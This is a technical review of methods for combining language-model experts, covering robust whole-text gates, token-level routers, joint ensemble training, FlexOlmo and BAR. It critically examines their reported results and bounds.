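Adjusting a gate so that the probabilities of all possible texts sum exactly to one is infeasible for a language model. The training algorithm replaces this condition with a penalty, which turns the game into one with three players. Each batch contains equally many texts from every domain, and training repeats three updates:

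1. The adversary updates the domain weights $q_k$ as GroupDRO does, using the average loss $\ell_k$ on each domain.
2. The constraint player estimates the total probability $Z$ and adds $\eta_\mu(Z-1)$ to the penalty coefficient $\mu$.
3. The gate takes a gradient step to reduce $\sum_kq_k\ell_k+\mu(Z-1)$.

If the total exceeds one, $\mu$ rises until the excess probability is heavily penalized. The estimate of $Z$ is the batch average of $\pi_g(x)/u(x)$, where $u(x)=\frac1K\sum_k\pi_k(x)$ is the equal mixture of the experts. This treats the batch as if it were sampled from $u$, which is a poor approximation when the experts are weak. The true total can't exceed $K$, though, so an error in the estimate can make the loss look better by at most $\log K$ nats per text.

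The convergence proof assumes that the problem is convex in the gate, which is not true for a neural gate. The adversary also uses the ordinary loss, although the paper explains that minimising the worst-case loss differs from minimising the worst-case divergence. In the counting task below, the domain weights settled at one half each, but those domains are equally hard. In the experiment with real texts, the experts' losses ranged from 4.72 nats per token for code to 5.62 for educational web pages. With the adversary's published step size of 0.05 and losses summed over 128 tokens, this gap would multiply the weight of web pages relative to code by about 300 in one update. Subtracting a reference loss for each domain, as DoReMi does, might prevent this.

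The paper bounds the difference between training and test loss in terms of the complexity of the small gate rather than that of the large experts. But the bound contains a factor at least as large as the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability of any text. If losses range from 4 to 6 nats per token, this ratio is about $10^{111}$ for texts of 128 tokens, so the bound is uninformative at that length.

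### From whole texts to single tokens

The gate reads a complete text before setting its weights, so the probability of the first token can depend on the last, and the model can't write a text one token at a time. Rejection sampling is an exact alternative. A randomly chosen expert writes a whole text, and the system accepts it with probability $\pi_g(x)/\sum_k\pi_k(x)$. On average, the system accepts one candidate in $K$, and every expert must score each candidate.

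To avoid this cost, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong train a router that sees only the earlier tokens $x_{<t}$. The resulting model is

$$\pi_r(x)=\prod_t\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k(x_{<t})\,\pi_k(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The router learns from texts sampled from the gated model, a process called distillation. Because the experts are frozen, the system can run them once on these texts and store the probability that each expert assigned to each token. Training the router then doesn't require running the experts again.

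The ideal router weight for an expert is the probability that the text came from that expert, given the tokens so far. With these weights, the router reproduces the gated model exactly, so distillation need not introduce any error. Generation takes one pass, although each step still requires a prediction from every expert with substantial weight.

### Counting up and down

The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers between 0 and 99. In one domain each number was one higher than the last, and in the other it was one lower, wrapping around between 99 and 0. The experts were two small transformers. The paper compared the gated system with single transformers trained on an equal mixture, one of about the same size and one about 1.5 times as large. "Oracle" models were also trained separately for each test mixture.

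The gated model beat the single models trained on the equal mixture at all 11 test proportions. It also beat the larger oracle when each domain made up at least 30% of the test data. A router distilled from 5,000 sampled sequences performed almost as well as the whole-text gate. The router's probabilities sum to one by construction, so faulty normalisation can't explain its advantage over the larger single model.

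The paper attributes the advantage to the contradiction between the rules, but the rules conflict only at the second number. From the third number on, a single model can determine the direction from the previous two numbers and continue the sequence. On a balanced mixture, the lowest possible loss is $\log100$ for the first number, $\log2$ for the second and zero for the rest, with or without a gate.

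The paper takes the concave curve of the oracles' losses across the test mixtures as a sign of interference, but a perfect oracle's loss, $\log100+H(q)$ per sequence, is also concave. An oracle with a higher loss than the gated model must therefore have learned its task imperfectly. The single models had one layer and were trained for 800 steps. If the batch size was 64, as stated, those steps covered only half of the combined training data, while each expert was trained on all the data for its domain.

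### Wikipedia, code and web text

The second experiment used Wikipedia articles, source code and educational web pages. Each expert had about 6.5 million parameters and trained on 80,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The gate added about 290,000 parameters. The comparison models, each with about 20 million parameters, were a single transformer and a standard mixture of experts trained jointly with its router. The table gives the loss in nats per token, with standard deviations over five runs.

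| Model | Different random starts | Different data splits |
|---|---|---|
| Gated experts | 4.994 ± 0.013 | 5.087 ± 0.141 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 5.080 ± 0.009 | 5.245 ± 0.269 |
| Single retrained model | 5.133 ± 0.010 | 5.306 ± 0.257 |

The lead of 0.139 over the single model corresponds to about 13% lower perplexity. The gated model also led on six other test mixtures, by 0.10 to 0.18. In all of these, each domain's share was between one sixth and one half, so the experiment didn't test the worst case, in which all the text comes from a single domain.

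Almost none of this lead can come from the gate. No gate weight exceeds one, so the gated model's probability for a text is at most $\sum_k\pi_k(x)$, or $K$ times the equal mixture $u(x)$. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong use this inequality for rejection sampling, but it also implies that

$$-\log u(x)\ \le\ -\log\pi_g(x)+\log K.$$

With three experts and 128 tokens, $\log K$ is 0.009 nats per token. An equal mixture of the same experts, with no trained gate, would therefore have had a loss of at most 5.003, still well below both comparison models, but the paper doesn't include this baseline. The mixture can also generate text token by token, weighting each expert in proportion to the probability that expert assigned to the preceding tokens. This is the distribution-weighted rule with equal values of $z$.

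The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't explain the lead either, because with three domains it is at most $\log3$ nats per text, again 0.009 per token. Differences in capacity and training are likelier causes, but the published model sizes are inconsistent. The experts have a reported embedding dimension of 256 and use GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each expert's embedding table alone would therefore have 12.9 million parameters, about twice the reported total for an expert. If the reported dimension is right, the three experts together were about twice as large as the single model.

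A larger run combined three experts of about 1.6 billion parameters each through a gate of about 2.5 million parameters. The gated model's loss was 4.734 ± 0.006, compared with 4.829 ± 0.012 for a single 4.9-billion-parameter model, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. Both losses are very high for models of this size. In the DoReMi experiments, a 280-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.39 in its worst domain, although the data and tokens were different. Making the experts about 250 times larger lowered the gated model's loss by only 0.26. The models probably had too little training data, so the result may not carry over to well-trained ones.

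### Training models to be combined

Frozen experts never learn how the system will combine them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, instead train all the members for their combined prediction. They describe an ensemble by a distribution $Q$ over model parameters $\theta$ and solve

$$\min_Q\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\Big(\int f(x_i;\theta)\,dQ(\theta),\,y_i\Big)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(Q).$$

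An ensemble of ten equally weighted networks corresponds to a $Q$ that puts a tenth of its weight on each of ten parameter settings. The term $\mathcal E(Q)$ is the negative entropy, which discourages $Q$ from concentrating on a few settings.

The average prediction is linear in $Q$, so the objective is convex in $Q$ if the loss is convex in the prediction. This holds even when each network is highly non-linear in its parameters. Convexity is generally lost if the system averages parameters instead of predictions, for example by merging low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model's weight matrices.

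On handwritten digits, ten small networks trained jointly did better than ten trained separately. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for eight commonsense tasks. Merging eight separately trained adapters gave an average accuracy of 87.3%, while averaging the outputs of eight jointly trained adapters gave 89.3%. The second system took eight times as much compute to train and to run. The two-point gain may not come from joint training, because the systems also combined their adapters differently.

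Unlike the robust gate, this approach minimises the average loss rather than the loss on the worst mixture, and it gives its members the same weights for every input. The joint objective is also the kind of blended error that Jacobs and colleagues avoided in 1991.

### FlexOlmo: experts from separate data owners

A gate that uses one set of weights for a whole text can gain at most $\log K$ nats over an equal mixture. A router that can change experts at every token and layer doesn't have this limit. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built such a router for experts whose owners never share their data.

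Training starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward networks and trains the copy as an expert on private data, alongside the frozen original. The attention layers also stay frozen. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, experts that have never trained together are easier to combine.

The router has one vector per expert and scores a token by the dot product of that vector and the token's own vector. Each owner starts with the average embedding of some of its documents and adjusts this vector during training. Merging the experts then only requires stacking their vectors. Because each expert was trained alongside only the public model, a negative bias makes the router less likely to choose it. An optional final step tunes the router on public texts that resemble the private ones.

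Shi and colleagues simulated seven private datasets and trained each expert on 50 billion tokens. The merged model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion per token. The table compares its scores with those of the public model, the expert for the relevant domain and Branch-Train-Merge (BTM). BTM averages the outputs of separately trained models, giving more weight to models that assign the test input a higher probability, much like the equal mixture described above. In this comparison, BTM used the best two models for each input.

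| Task | Public model | Domain's own expert | BTM | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 54.3 |
| **Mean of all task groups** | **42.4** | | **47.6** | **52.4** |

BTM did poorly on mathematics, probably because a model can predict the words of a question well without being able to answer it. Any rule that chooses experts by the probability they assign to the input has this weakness. FlexOlmo recovered most of the mathematics expert's ability, but it scored four to five points below each domain's own expert on mathematics, code and poetry. It scored higher than the domain's own expert on news and scientific literature.

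The paper's headline gain over the public model is 41%, but these means differ by 24%. The merged model also uses almost three times as many parameters per token as the public one.

A test with four datasets gives a fairer comparison with joint training. FlexOlmo scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for a jointly trained mixture of experts that used the same amount of computation but half the data. With all the data and twice the computation, the joint model reached 51.5. FlexOlmo's score fell to 38.8 when the experts were not trained to work with the public model.

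An owner can later withdraw by removing its expert. Removing the news expert lowered the score on news writing and hardly affected other tasks. Sharing an expert carries some privacy risk. When Shi and colleagues prompted the merged model with the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, it reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data.

The Danish Foundation Models project has since based its own architecture on FlexOlmo, according to *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) by Ai2, the research institute that led FlexOlmo's development.

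### BAR: adding skills to a finished model

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) adapted this design to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Its method, BAR, adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Freezing all the shared layers worked badly, perhaps because the new skills also require changes in attention. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers in the later stages of each expert's training, then averages the resulting versions of these layers when it merges the experts. Finally, it trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data from all domains.

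| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 94.0 |
| Retraining, fine-tuning stages only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 92.8 |
| Retraining, all later stages | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 | 90.4 |

BAR outperformed the first kind of retraining partly because its mathematics and code experts had an extra, earlier stage of training on large collections of domain text. Retraining that included this stage scored 1.4 points higher than BAR overall and almost ten points higher on code.

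BAR's main advantage is that a developer can add or replace one expert without retraining the rest. As Morrison and colleagues added the other three experts, the mathematics score fell only from 57.9 to 56.2. However, the chat score was ten points below the original model's, even though the system kept that model's feed-forward networks as a frozen expert. Freezing an expert therefore doesn't guarantee that the combined model keeps that expert's abilities, because the shared layers and the router also affect the output.

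Neither FlexOlmo nor BAR trains for the worst mixture of domains, and both papers report average scores on tasks related to their training domains or to general ability. BAR's router also learns from examples of every domain, so the results provide little evidence about how it would choose experts in a new domain.
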